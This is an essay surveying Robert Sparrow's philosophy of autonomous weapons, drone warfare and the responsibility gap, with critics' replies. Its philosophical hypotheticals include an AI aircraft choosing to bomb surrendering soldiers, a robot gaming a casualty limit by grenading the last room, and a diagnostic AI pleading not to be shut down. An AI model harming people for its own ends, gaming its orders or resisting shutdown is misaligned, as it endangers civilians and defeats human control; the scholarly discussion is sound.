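# Robert Sparrow on killer robots, responsibility gaps and the ethics of robots

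## Robert Sparrow, robotic weapons and the rules of war

Robert Sparrow is a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne, Australia, who works on the ethics of new technologies. In a 2007 paper, "Killer Robots", he argued that when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. He has since written on remotely piloted drones, on robots that care for old people or keep them company, and on superintelligent AI. Throughout this work, he considers whether a robot is an agent or a tool through which people act.

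Sparrow is a professor in Monash's Philosophy Program and an Associate Investigator in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), an Australian research centre with a node at Monash. The centre's page on him, *Robert Sparrow*, lists both posts. Weapons are only one of his subjects. His *Publications* list goes back to a 1999 paper on the ethics of terraforming and includes work on cochlear implants, cloning and gene editing.

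Sparrow came to military robots indirectly, as he explained in a 2010 interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*. Just war theory had interested him since he began philosophy at 17, partly because Australian governments kept following the United States into wars. In his first papers on machines, he used hypothetical artificial intelligences to try out ideas in moral psychology, and robot pets such as Sony's Aibo to think about virtue and deception. While reading about robotics for the paper on robot pets, he noticed how much of the research the military funded.

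### What counts as an autonomous weapon

People who argue about autonomous weapons often have different machines in mind. At one end of the range is the antipersonnel mine, which "decides" when to explode using a pressure sensor. At the other is a human being, or a hypothetical AI with human capacities, who can act for moral reasons and answer for the result. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) points out that there is little to debate at either end. If autonomous weapons are just elaborate mines, it is hard to see why they are controversial, and if they need human capacities, nobody in 2016 was close to building one.

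A remotely piloted weapon such as the American Predator drone fits awkwardly on this range. The drone is far more sophisticated than a mine, but people leave less of the decision to kill to it, because a human operator decides when to fire. A weapon's place on the range depends on how much of the choice of target people hand over to it, which has little to do with how advanced its hardware is.

Sparrow's working definition of an autonomous weapon system has two parts. People can task the system with identifying possible targets and choosing which to attack, without human oversight, and the system is complex enough that, even when it functions perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. The first part agrees with the US Department of Defense's definition. He added the second to exclude automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming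 missiles, and to pick out machines whose behaviour we would struggle to explain without talking as if they had reasons. His paradigm case is a weapon whose behaviour depends on machine learning or genetic algorithms.

The words "and why" matter here, as an older weapon shows. The Harpy, which Sparrow described in the 2026 Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Its users fire it towards a place where they expect air defence radars, and when someone switches a radar on, the Harpy homes in and crashes into it. No human oversees that last step. Nobody knows beforehand which radar it will hit, though everybody knows why it will hit that one. The same is true of a mine, since the person who lays it does not know who will step on it. So the Harpy seems to meet the first part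 of the 2016 definition and only half of the second.

A harder case came ten years after the definition. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises the New York Times's findings, operators had directed the drone to that station. Its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, then selected a target by itself in the final stretch of flight. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching a tank.

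Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the same investigation, describes the evidence that nobody was steering the drone, which comes mostly from wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six in which this one flew transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars inside such drones. The minicomputer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was not encrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and code showing which kinds of object it was trained to attack. The account relies on Ukrainian officials and specialists, and the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the Times article.

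Press reports, including Ruberry's (2026) *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, called the drone fully autonomous. Luke Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, called the strike the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, though he accepts that the civilians were not the target. The Insider reports a narrower claim by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind causing civilian deaths.

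Sparrow told Jacobin it was not clear to him that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had decided that it would attack gas cylinders, picked the station and launched it. He compared it to Ukrainian drones that chase a person or a tank after an operator has designated it. It struck him as new that the user was Russian, that the chip was so easy to get, and that civilians had died.

The comparison with the Ukrainian drones is not exact, because their operator picks the individual target. At Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian account is right, people picked a place and a kind of target, and the software picked the tank. That arguably meets the first part of Sparrow's definition. The second part is more doubtful, since anyone who had read the code would know what the drone was looking for, even if a trained recognition system can mistake something else for a propane tank. In any case,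 the drone looks like a crude tool, and the strike is a poor test of machine targeting. The three people died because the drone could not fly round a building, and nothing in the reports suggests that the software had selected them.

### The rules of war and the pressure towards autonomy

Just war theory separates the question of when a state may start a war (*jus ad bellum*) from the question of how the parties may fight it (*jus in bello*). The rules of *jus in bello* bind both sides, regardless of which was right to go to war. Distinction requires fighters to aim attacks only at legitimate military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage sought. Nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture.

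The last two rules have a treaty basis in Articles 57 and 41 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Sparrow cites. He extends the idea of being out of the fight to ships. A warship that is holed below the waterline and needs its whole crew to keep it afloat is no longer a military threat. On radar it may look exactly like a working warship, so identifying a ship as a warship is not enough to decide whether it may be sunk.

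Sparrow thinks armed forces have military reasons not to keep humans in charge of robotic weapons, even though the rules of war demand so much judgement. His first reason is communications. A long-range drone sends huge amounts of data by satellite and radio, which limits how many a force can fly at once and restricts them to states with access to satellites. An enemy can jam the link or destroy the satellite. Submarines have to keep silent before and during combat to avoid detection, so remote control hardly works for them. The speed of combat is another reason, especially in the air, where survival may depend on combining information from several sources and deciding within seconds. The last reason is the drawbacks of human operators. Flying a Predator is very boring most of the time, tired pilots cause accidents, and pilots need training, salaries and medical care. This reason is the weakest,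 and Sparrow himself notes that software complex enough to replace the pilots might be very expensive to develop and debug.

He had already predicted an "arms race to autonomy" in the 2010 interview, where he called the military's promise to always keep a human in the loop a politically expedient fiction. The drones at Zaporizhzhia support his view, at least on communications, because a drone without an antenna has no control link to jam.

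### Easier wars

Many of Sparrow's worries about robotic weapons do not depend on autonomy and apply equally to a Predator with a human pilot in Nevada. His main worry concerns *jus ad bellum*. A government that can attack from far away without losing its own soldiers has one less reason to hold back. In 2010 Sparrow thought this had already happened with American Predator strikes in Pakistan and northern Africa. He also feared that if major powers kept heavily armed drones or uncrewed submarines on permanent patrol just outside each other's territory, the risk of accidental war would rise, and that it might rise further if the patrols were autonomous. His chapter "Robotic Weapons and the Future of War" (2011) is part of a literature on what autonomy adds to these dangers, including the possibility that the weapons attack their designers.

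Defenders of drones say that a precise strike kills fewer civilians than the cruder attack it replaces. Sparrow (2013), in *War without virtue?*, replies that a count of the dead must include people who die in strikes that no government would have ordered without drones. That seems the right way to count, but it is very hard to do because it requires knowing which strikes governments would not otherwise have ordered.

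The Yale philosopher Paul Kahn raises a different objection, which concerns what he calls "riskless warfare". Soldiers may normally kill enemy soldiers because those soldiers threaten them. If everyone on one side sits thousands of kilometres away, the enemy threatens none of them, and Kahn concludes that killing would then need the kind of justification police need, based on what the particular person has done. Sparrow had counted at least 23 ethical issues about robotic weapons and thought this the most important, but he did not accept the argument as it stood. The ordinary rules allow an attack on a sleeping soldier, who is no threat at that moment either. Sparrow suspected that an enemy who is not threatening us now still differs from one who only wishes he could, and said he was still trying to work out how.

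Sparrow dismisses the popular complaint that drones are wrong because they kill from a distance. Crossbows also killed from a distance, and people who launch cruise missiles never see their targets. A drone operator watches the target before and after the strike, and so may be more reluctant to kill than an artillery gunner.

### Courage from a console

Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense, announced a medal for drone operators that would have outranked the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. The plan caused an outcry, and the Pentagon cancelled it in April 2013. In *Drones, courage, and military culture*, Sparrow (2015) takes the outcry as a sign that many people do not believe drone operators are really at war. He asks, both there and in *War without virtue?*, what happens to a military culture built around the "good warrior" when more and more of its members fight from a desk.

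The 2013 paper discusses four virtues. Courage is the most obviously affected, since an operator whom no enemy can reach has no physical danger to fear. Loyalty suffers because nobody's life depends on it. Even a B-52 crew bombing from beyond the range of enemy guns trusts its life to the people who maintain the aircraft, but a drone crew does not. Honour depends partly on the respect of one's enemies and of the civilians among whom one fights, and operators never meet either. Mercy means sparing someone out of compassion for that particular person, and Sparrow doubts that a video feed conveys enough of a person's reality to support it. He also worries that operators who watch terrified people die on screen will grow callous over time.

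Sparrow's point about mercy depends on a claim about images and reality that he calls plausible but does not defend there. His argument about courage is better developed. In a serious reply in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Jesse Kirkpatrick argued that the critics' idea of risk is too narrow. He argued that operators risk psychological injury and may need moral courage both to kill and to refuse an unlawful order.

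In response, Sparrow grants that the job takes courage, since two studies of US Air Force personnel had found that some operators suffer symptoms characteristic of post-traumatic stress disorder, at rates comparable to those among pilots of crewed aircraft. But he denies that this is, for the most part, *martial* courage. Medics and chaplains also risk trauma, and military lawyers and accountants may also have to defy orders. If refusing to kill shows the most moral courage, then conscientious objectors have more of it than anyone, and it would be odd to call that a warrior's virtue. He makes an exception for operators who kill reluctantly, in full awareness of what killing means, and who may therefore show a moral courage that is distinctively martial. He leaves open how many operators do so, because some published accounts describe anguish and others eagerness.

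One might ask why anybody but a soldier should care whether the courage is martial. Sparrow concedes that there is "a very large gap" between his conclusion and the claim that using drones is wrong, and that civilians under attack may well prefer a diligent technician to a brave man with a less accurate weapon. His better answer is that as long as fighting takes courage, people will fight only for causes they believe are worth the risk. This brings the argument from virtue back to the worry about easier wars, and it faces the same difficulty because, as he admits, the danger to soldiers has never stopped wars.

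### The duty to use drones, and the case for arms control

The best-known defender of drones in this debate is Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who, according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, served eight years on active duty in the US Air Force and taught at its academy. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes a passage in which he describes drones as one more step in a long history of moving the warrior away from his foe for his own protection. He argues that if the cause is just and a drone can do the job, sending a pilot needlessly risks a life. *The Moral Case for Drones* (2012) reports that he therefore considers using drones obligatory, "other things being equal".

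Sparrow partly agrees. In "Building a Better WarBot" (2009) he treated using robots for work such as clearing mines as a duty where possible, while drawing attention to the effects of remote operation on the operators. In the interview he extended the duty to remotely piloted weapons, saying that using a Predator will often be required if the alternative puts a person in danger. He and Strawser disagree mainly about whether other things are equal, which Strawser thinks they mostly are. Sparrow thinks that it can be right to use a weapon once it exists and still wrong to develop it, because its existence makes war more likely.

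Strawser objects that this argument would oblige states to give up any weapon that gives them a large advantage, and that it rests on unreliable guesses about the future. Sparrow answers the first objection by distinguishing unilateral disarmament from arms control. Rivals can agree on limits together, so no state has to disarm alone, and it makes sense to start with new weapons because states will not readily surrender the arsenals they already have. This seems a good answer. He answers the second objection by saying only that judging whether a class of weapons lowers the threshold of conflict is a familiar part of arms control and not especially difficult. Strawser could fairly ask for a fuller answer.

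Sparrow had worked out what such limits might cover in "Predators or Plowshares?" (2009). A proper regime would restrict the range of robotic weapons; the number, yield and range of the munitions they carry; how long they can loiter; and their capacity for autonomous action. All but the last of these limits would also apply to a Predator controlled by a human, as one would expect if the aim is to prevent wars. He did not base his case for limits on cruelty, since he saw no reason to think that robots cause unnecessary suffering in the way that nerve gas does. He proposed starting with bilateral or regional agreements because he did not expect a quick global treaty. The United States and Israel led the field and had no interest in limits until competitors could threaten them with similar weapons.

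The International Committee for Robot Arms Control was also founded in 2009, and ADM+S lists Sparrow among its founding members. In *Robots and respect*, he cites the committee's 2009 mission statement alongside his own paper when he suggests that a global treaty may be the only way to stop states from developing and fielding autonomous weapons.

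## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime

Sparrow's case for arms control would hold even if a human fired every robotic weapon, but his best-known argument applies only to weapons that choose their own targets. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion about orders, and that the machine had reasons for the attack. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or the bombing would frighten other soldiers who saw it. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the machine does it.

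Sparrow says in a note that the "reasons" could simply be what an observer calls the result of a calculation that weighs battlefield factors. A weapon instructed to preserve friendly forces and damage enemy morale might well arrive at such a result.

His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can fight a just war unless we can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot fairly blame an autonomous weapon's programmers for what it chooses to do.
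3. We cannot fairly blame the commander who sent it either.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because we cannot punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

### Why someone must answer for the dead

Sparrow rests the opening premise mainly on respect. He argues that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, or could be held responsible. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds, on practical grounds, that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people responsible, and that wars would be much worse without prosecutions. Rules such as distinction also presuppose somebody whose conduct they govern.

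For Sparrow, a weapon fails the condition when its nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties, not whenever an accident has no culprit. He thinks this impossibility is part of what is wrong with antipersonnel mines, since the people who lay them leave it to chance who dies.

### The programmer and the commander

Programmers deserve blame if they were negligent, but a weapon can commit a war crime even when they were not. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

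The armed forces prefer to blame the commander, as we do with artillery. An officer who orders long-range fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for the result. Sparrow thinks this is adequate for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But people advertise autonomous weapons as "smart", meaning that they choose targets well. If the machine really chooses, the officer's orders influence the choice but do not determine it. The more autonomous the machine, the greater the risk that we punish an officer for a decision he did not control.

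Both steps rely on the general principle that an autonomous agent's actions come from its own ends, so we cannot hold anyone else responsible for them. Sparrow calls this an oversimplification in another note, since other people can share responsibility for the circumstances in which an agent acts. Several of his critics build on roughly that point.

### Why punishment has to hurt

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible means treating them as a proper object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. To hold the robot responsible, we must therefore at least be able to imagine punishing it. He considers docking its wages (if it earned any), restraining it, giving it electric shocks through its damage sensors, and destroying it.

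He says none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way we could take seriously. A grieving relative who asks whether the robot has been punished enough will not be satisfied to hear that its gears need oil, or that it can no longer play chess online. If we later found that another weapon had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it something. So a robot we could punish would have to be a moral person, whose pain and death make the same demands on us as a human being's.

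People want robots to fight so that fewer soldiers die. But a robot that could be held responsible for its crimes would itself be a soldier, and its death would matter as much as a human soldier's. Building such a robot would solve the problem of responsibility but defeat the purpose of sending robots to fight.

Sparrow's *The Turing Triage Test* (2004) had already asked how we would recognise a machine that is a moral person. The name refers to Alan Turing's test, which treats a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a human being's. In Sparrow's version, a fire has cut a hospital's power, and a doctor can keep only one of two patients on life support. Later the hospital's diagnostic AI, which passes Turing's test, starts to draw on the power keeping the surviving patient alive. The doctor must either let the patient die or switch off the AI, which will destroy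 it, and the AI pleads to be spared. Sparrow argues that machines will have become moral persons when this second choice is as real a dilemma as the first, so that it could sometimes be reasonable to save the machine.

Sparrow rejects the view that being a person is only a matter of cognitive abilities, because on that view a sufficiently advanced AI would pass. He holds that the idea of a person belongs to a network of responses such as grief, remorse and sympathy, and that machines cannot pass until they have bodies and faces as expressive as ours. This may overstate the importance of expression, since a paralysed patient who cannot move her face is no less a person. In 2007 he relies on this paper when he says he believes that machines will never qualify for punishment.

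### Child soldiers and the final dilemma

A machine might then have enough autonomy to relieve its commander of responsibility but not enough to bear any itself. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that this is possible. Children make decisions, and the adults who send them into battle do not fully control what they do. Yet children do not understand the moral side of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow concludes that when armies of children kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. He expects robot weapons to be in the same position "for the foreseeable future".

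If we insisted that the commander take the blame, we would sometimes punish an officer for something he could not control. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer, if we blame him.

Writers now call this problem the responsibility gap, a phrase that Andreas Matthias had used in 2004 but that does not appear in Sparrow's 2007 paper. Simpson and Müller (2015) explain in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that Matthias had in mind any machine that adapts to its surroundings, so that nobody can fully predict its behaviour. Sparrow's version is narrower, because he thinks the commander is still responsible when a machine is merely unpredictable. For him, the gap exists only when the machine has some claim to be acting for reasons of its own.

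### Blaming the commander after all

Simpson and Müller reject the lesson that Sparrow draws from child soldiers. They agree that a responsibility gap can exist. In 1993 two ten-year-olds abducted and murdered a British toddler, James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Even when the task is innocent, such as driving, an adult who hands a learner the keys and stays at home is negligent and responsible for a resulting crash. They argue that people who give weapons to nearly autonomous robots are likewise responsible for what the robots do with them.

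This seems right whenever the people in charge knew, or should have known, that the machine might do something terrible. It also fits Sparrow's admission that others can share responsibility for the circumstances in which an agent acts. But it does not cover a commander who had excellent grounds to trust the weapon, because he was not negligent.

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, disputes the steps about programmers and commanders together. In a military hierarchy, people at different levels share responsibility, and superiors limit the freedom of those below them. He argues that when an autonomous weapon operates within that hierarchy, we can attribute its actions to its creators and to its civilian and military superiors. This usefully corrects the search for a single culprit, since one official may approve a badly tested weapon and another may send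 it somewhere unsuitable. But if each of them acted reasonably, it is hard to see what blame they would share.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's claims about programmers and machines but dispute his claim that blaming the commander must be unfair. A president or general could agree, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to a ship's captain answering for the crew. The leader would be responsible because they had consented to be, whether or not they caused the crime. They argue that the robots should not be deployed unless someone accepts this responsibility.

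Their proposal handles the final dilemma well, because an officer who freely accepted the risk has much less reason to complain of unfairness. It also fits Sparrow's wording, since he asks that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible" for the killing. But consent does not make the officer the person who committed the crime, just as a man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence does not become guilty of his brother's offence. The relatives of the dead would learn who had signed for the robot but not why it bombed people who were surrendering.

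### A fair share of the risk

In the other half of their reply, Simpson and Müller attack the opening premise, that someone must be responsible for the deaths. They compare the robot to a bridge, which an engineer builds to a required standard of reliability that they call its tolerance level. If a once-in-300-years flood then destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame, because making it stronger would have taken resources better used elsewhere. They think a robot could likewise kill civilians without anyone being to blame, provided that the people who built, regulated and used it had met the required standard.

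A bridge serves the people who cross it, whereas a weapon imposes its risks on civilians who never agreed to them. So Simpson and Müller ask what makes such a risk fair, using an example they adapt from James Lenman. Suppose that each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which means 40 expected deaths. Four policies would reduce the total:

| Policy | Who bears what risk | Expected deaths |
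|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people: 1 in 19 million; the other 1 million: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people: none; the other 10 million: 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone: 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than they were. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. H would be fairer than G if it were available. Simpson and Müller argue that robots can only offer something like G, because robots remove the risk to one side's soldiers but leave some risk to the other side's civilians. In their view, using a force that includes robots can be fair only if the civilians' risk of unjust death is lower than it would be with an all-human force and as low as the technology allows. They do not claim that meeting these conditions settles whether to use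 the weapons.

Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, objects that their examples, such as software that distinguishes artillery from cars, involve too little autonomy to raise Sparrow's problem. He seems to overlook what they say about child soldiers. His other objection is better. Suppose an army trains its soldiers so well that they endanger civilians less than any soldiers before them. If one of them murders a prisoner, we still need to decide whether he deserves punishment, and we can't decide that from the army's good record.

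So the argument about risk succeeds for malfunctions. Sparrow had already allowed for accidents, and a well-tested weapon that rarely goes wrong does not make it *typically* impossible to hold someone responsible. But his example is a deliberate killing, and if a machine could really commit one, we could not use statistics about its reliability to determine who had done wrong.

### Disciplining a machine that feels nothing

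Sparrow argues that a machine cannot be held responsible because it cannot be punished. In *Punishing Robots*, Zając accepts that a robot without feelings cannot suffer, but points out that punishment has several purposes. We can incapacitate a robot by switching it off and rehabilitate it by retraining it. We can even deter it by threatening its goals. Suppose it is ordered to clear a house of armed opponents without killing more than three unarmed people. Each unarmed person it kills brings it closer to failing the mission, so it has an incentive to avoid killing any. Punishing a robot cannot achieve retribution, but Zając doubts that retribution matters enough to outweigh the lives such weapons might save. States already give up retribution for other ends, as when the Allies granted Emperor Hirohito immunity.

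Zając also gives an awkward example, in which a robot has to clear four rooms with three civilians in each. If it clears the first three without killing a civilian, it could throw grenades into the last one and still obey its orders. He takes this to show that human supervision is always desirable. It also shows that this kind of deterrence is very different from understanding why killing civilians is wrong. And if commanders can control a robot this closely through its orders, they are probably responsible for what it does, which would leave no responsibility gap.

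Cogley goes further and argues that robots could deserve blame. He thinks military robots will have to learn from moral criticism to work among people, and that this will require "machine guilt", a state that represents an action as wrong, records how serious it was, and causes the robot to revise its behaviour. This state need not be painful. One function of blame is to get wrongdoers to acknowledge a fault, so a robot that can do this is a suitable target. Cogley grants that treatment which does no harm may not strictly be punishment, but he thinks it could serve the same respectable purposes. If it lacks only the pleasure of hurting someone, he does not count that as a loss. His robots would also avoid Sparrow's paradox, because machines that feel nothing would not have the moral standing of soldiers.

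He cites a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie, secretly controlled by the researchers, judged a game and wrongly told the players they had lost. Afterwards, 65% of the players held it accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. This is evidence about how people react to robots, but a robot could provoke the same reaction without deserving it.

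Together, Cogley and Zając weaken the link between responsibility and suffering, and Sparrow says in a note that punishment may not have to hurt if it aims at education and rehabilitation. But neither Cogley nor Zając shows that a machine can be guilty. Sparrow would put a machine's "guilt" in inverted commas, as he does its "suffering", and we can correct a machine's errors without thinking it has wronged anybody.

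### Agent or tool

The whole argument assumes that a machine can make genuine decisions for which it is not responsible. Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, finds this incoherent. On his view, the weapon is either a social institution in physical form, which leaves us with an ordinary problem of collective action, or a genuine agent, with responsibilities and also rights or interests. Child soldiers are a good answer to the charge of incoherence, because children make decisions for which we do not hold them fully responsible. But we have independent reasons to think that children make decisions, while it is in doubt whether a weapon does.

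Mukerji (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Drones*, rejects Sparrow's argument but keeps his conclusion. He proposes a simpler principle, that only beings capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. A drone is not such a being, so we should not let it decide who dies. An advantage of this principle is that it applies even if a general is willing to take the blame. But it too assumes that the drone makes the choice. If the drone is a tool, the person who launches it has made the choice, and that person is capable of responsibility.

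Sparrow came close to conceding the point in 2016. He suspected that his argument about responsibility "turns upon an understanding of autonomy that is richer and more demanding" than the working definition he was then using. He wrote that at least some planned weapons would probably have no agency at all, and that we should arguably think of them as carrying out the intentions of their users. This was a limited retreat, because he had already said in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. On that view, the people who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia are responsible for the three deaths there, even if they had little control over it in its last seconds.

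The concession means that the argument can prove a responsibility gap only for machines that really decide but cannot feel, and nobody has shown that such machines exist. For tool-like weapons, Simpson and Müller are right that the usual questions about negligence and risk are enough.

### When a human approves the strike

Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve every attack would help with this problem for a time, but he expects the speed of combat and the weakness of communication links to end the practice. When he wrote to the manager of Future Combat Systems, the program with which the US Army hoped to field a "robot army" by 2012, the manager quickly promised that a person would approve every attack.

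Even while humans still approve attacks, their approval may not be enough to make them responsible. Sparrow describes research on a system for fighter pilots that combines data from radar and other sensors and displays the result as moving icons. The icons show what each object probably is, whether it is friend or foe, how dangerous it is and where it is heading. The pilot has only seconds to act, which leaves no time to check this information. If the computer has labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile, a pilot who approves the attack does not know that the target is friendly, and unavoidable ignorance is normally an excuse.

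A person's approval therefore makes him responsible only to the extent that he can question the machine's reading of the scene. If he can't, we have to ask whether somebody was careless in building the system or in telling pilots to trust it, just as we would for a weapon that fired by itself. If the display is a tool like a faulty radar set, somebody may well have been careless. Sparrow also considers the possibility that the information is "deliberately" misleading, but that returns us to the case of a machine that has reasons of its own.

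### Human Rights Watch and the United Nations

Simpson and Müller call Sparrow's trilemma "the most important argument against killer robots" and say that variants of it generally form the central moral case in the policy debate. According to them, Human Rights Watch credits the trilemma in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report calling for a pre-emptive ban.

The organisation was nevertheless mainly concerned with the law. When it released that report, Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), it asks whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot would end up in court, which is Sparrow's list with the manufacturer added. According to Harvard Law School, whose human rights clinic co-published the report, it finds significant hurdles to accountability under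 both criminal and civil law.

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, submitted a report in May 2013 that raised many objections to autonomous weapons and called for national moratoria. That November, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on the subject. It is less clear how much Sparrow influenced Heyns or the states.

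Sparrow says he means both moral and legal responsibility, but his argument is about whom we can fairly blame, which can differ from whom a court can convict. A legislature could make commanders strictly liable for every unlawful killing by their robots, whether or not they were at fault. Someone would then be legally responsible, but Sparrow's dilemma would remain because courts would punish officers who did not deserve it. Conversely, a commander who recklessly deploys a bad weapon may deserve blame for the deaths but go free if the law requires proof that he intended them.

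Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), complains that the debate is still largely about legal compliance. In her view, years of writing on the responsibility gap have not bridged it in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. She understands responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects. Meeting that standard takes more than finding someone to put on trial, as does meeting Sparrow's demand that relatives learn who killed a soldier and why.

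## Accuracy, respect and the case for banning autonomous weapons

A general who promises to take responsibility for everything his robots do still has to decide whether to send robots or soldiers. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has helped to develop autonomous weapons, believes robots could become the more ethical choice because they could obey the laws of war better than people do. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow examines Arkin's case in two stages. He thinks the critics have the better argument in the first, but in the second he concedes more than many opponents of the weapons would like.

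Fear and anger often lead soldiers to act badly, and a robot feels neither. It can also risk its own destruction to confirm a target. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, avoid some human biases and combine information faster. To keep them within the law, he proposes an "ethical governor", a part of the software that checks each planned attack against a set of rules and blocks any that would break them.

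### Telling a target from everything else

Sparrow replies that Arkin underestimates how hard it is to recognise a legitimate target. A weapon that hunts armed men must tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, while moving, from any angle and in bad light. Even perfect recognition of weapons would not be enough, because in many places men carry guns as a matter of honour, peacekeepers carry them too, and an old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. Whether somebody is a combatant depends on context, often political context.

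Judging proportionality requires still more of a machine. The number of civilian deaths that is permissible in an attack depends on what the attack would achieve, whether the chance will come again and whether a less destructive method would work. To judge this, a machine would have to predict how the enemy will respond and know something of the wider strategy. In 2016 Sparrow found it difficult to imagine a computer doing so without human-level general intelligence. He expected this to rule out autonomous weapons in crowded places for the foreseeable future.

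A 2014 commission on drones had reached a similar conclusion. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, its chair recalls the finding that nobody could then program autonomous weapons to fight on the ground consistently with the Geneva Conventions. Much of this is now out of date as a claim about what computers can do. Current AI models can describe a cluttered scene, explain why a tank with children on it is probably not a target, and discuss the considerations that bear on proportionality. The commission's chair assumes that AI can now do the analytic reasoning, and asks whether it can also apply moral constraints.

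It is less clear that these abilities would be reliable in battle, where an enemy has strong reason to create conditions unlike those in which the weapon was trained. ARI, an American AI policy group, warns in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that nobody can reliably predict how a trained system will behave in such conditions.

Hardware is another limit. Armed forces want autonomy partly because they expect to lose contact with their weapons, and a weapon out of contact cannot use a model that runs in a distant data centre. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes one AI company's argument that this keeps its language models out of weapons, because it offers them only through the cloud. Smaller models will improve, so this limit may not last.

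### Whether ethics can be a set of rules

Sparrow's other objection to the governor is about the nature of ethics, and better recognition would not answer it. Arkin's design assumes that there are clear rules with a clear order of priority. Sparrow thinks philosophers have only sketched such rules, trying to systematise intuitions about particular cases that they still argue over. Applying even these sketches takes judgement.

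He also calls ethics "a realm of meanings". Intentionally killing someone is murder unless, for instance, it happens between combatants in war or in self-defence, so a machine that recognises murder has to apply concepts such as intention, legitimacy and justice. Even a rule that perfectly separated murders from other killings would not explain why murder is a great evil. Sparrow thinks we understand that only through a wider network of moral and emotional responses.

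Sparrow returned to the subject in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), which draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. He argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and not just for anyone in a similar situation. If a woman has to decide whether to move her father into a nursing home, for example, her friends can point out things she has missed. But she can't hand the decision to them, or to a computer, and accept the answer as she would the answer to a sum, because she is the one who will have acted on it.

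This is a good reason not to call a machine moral. It is a weaker objection to the modest version of Arkin's aim, to build a weapon that breaks the laws of war less often than soldiers do. A soldier who spares prisoners only because he fears a court martial still spares them, even though he has not understood why killing them would be evil. If the weapon is a tool, the person who launches it has to understand what murder is, and the governor is something like an elaborate safety catch. Sparrow's objection becomes serious when people let the governor replace that person's judgement.

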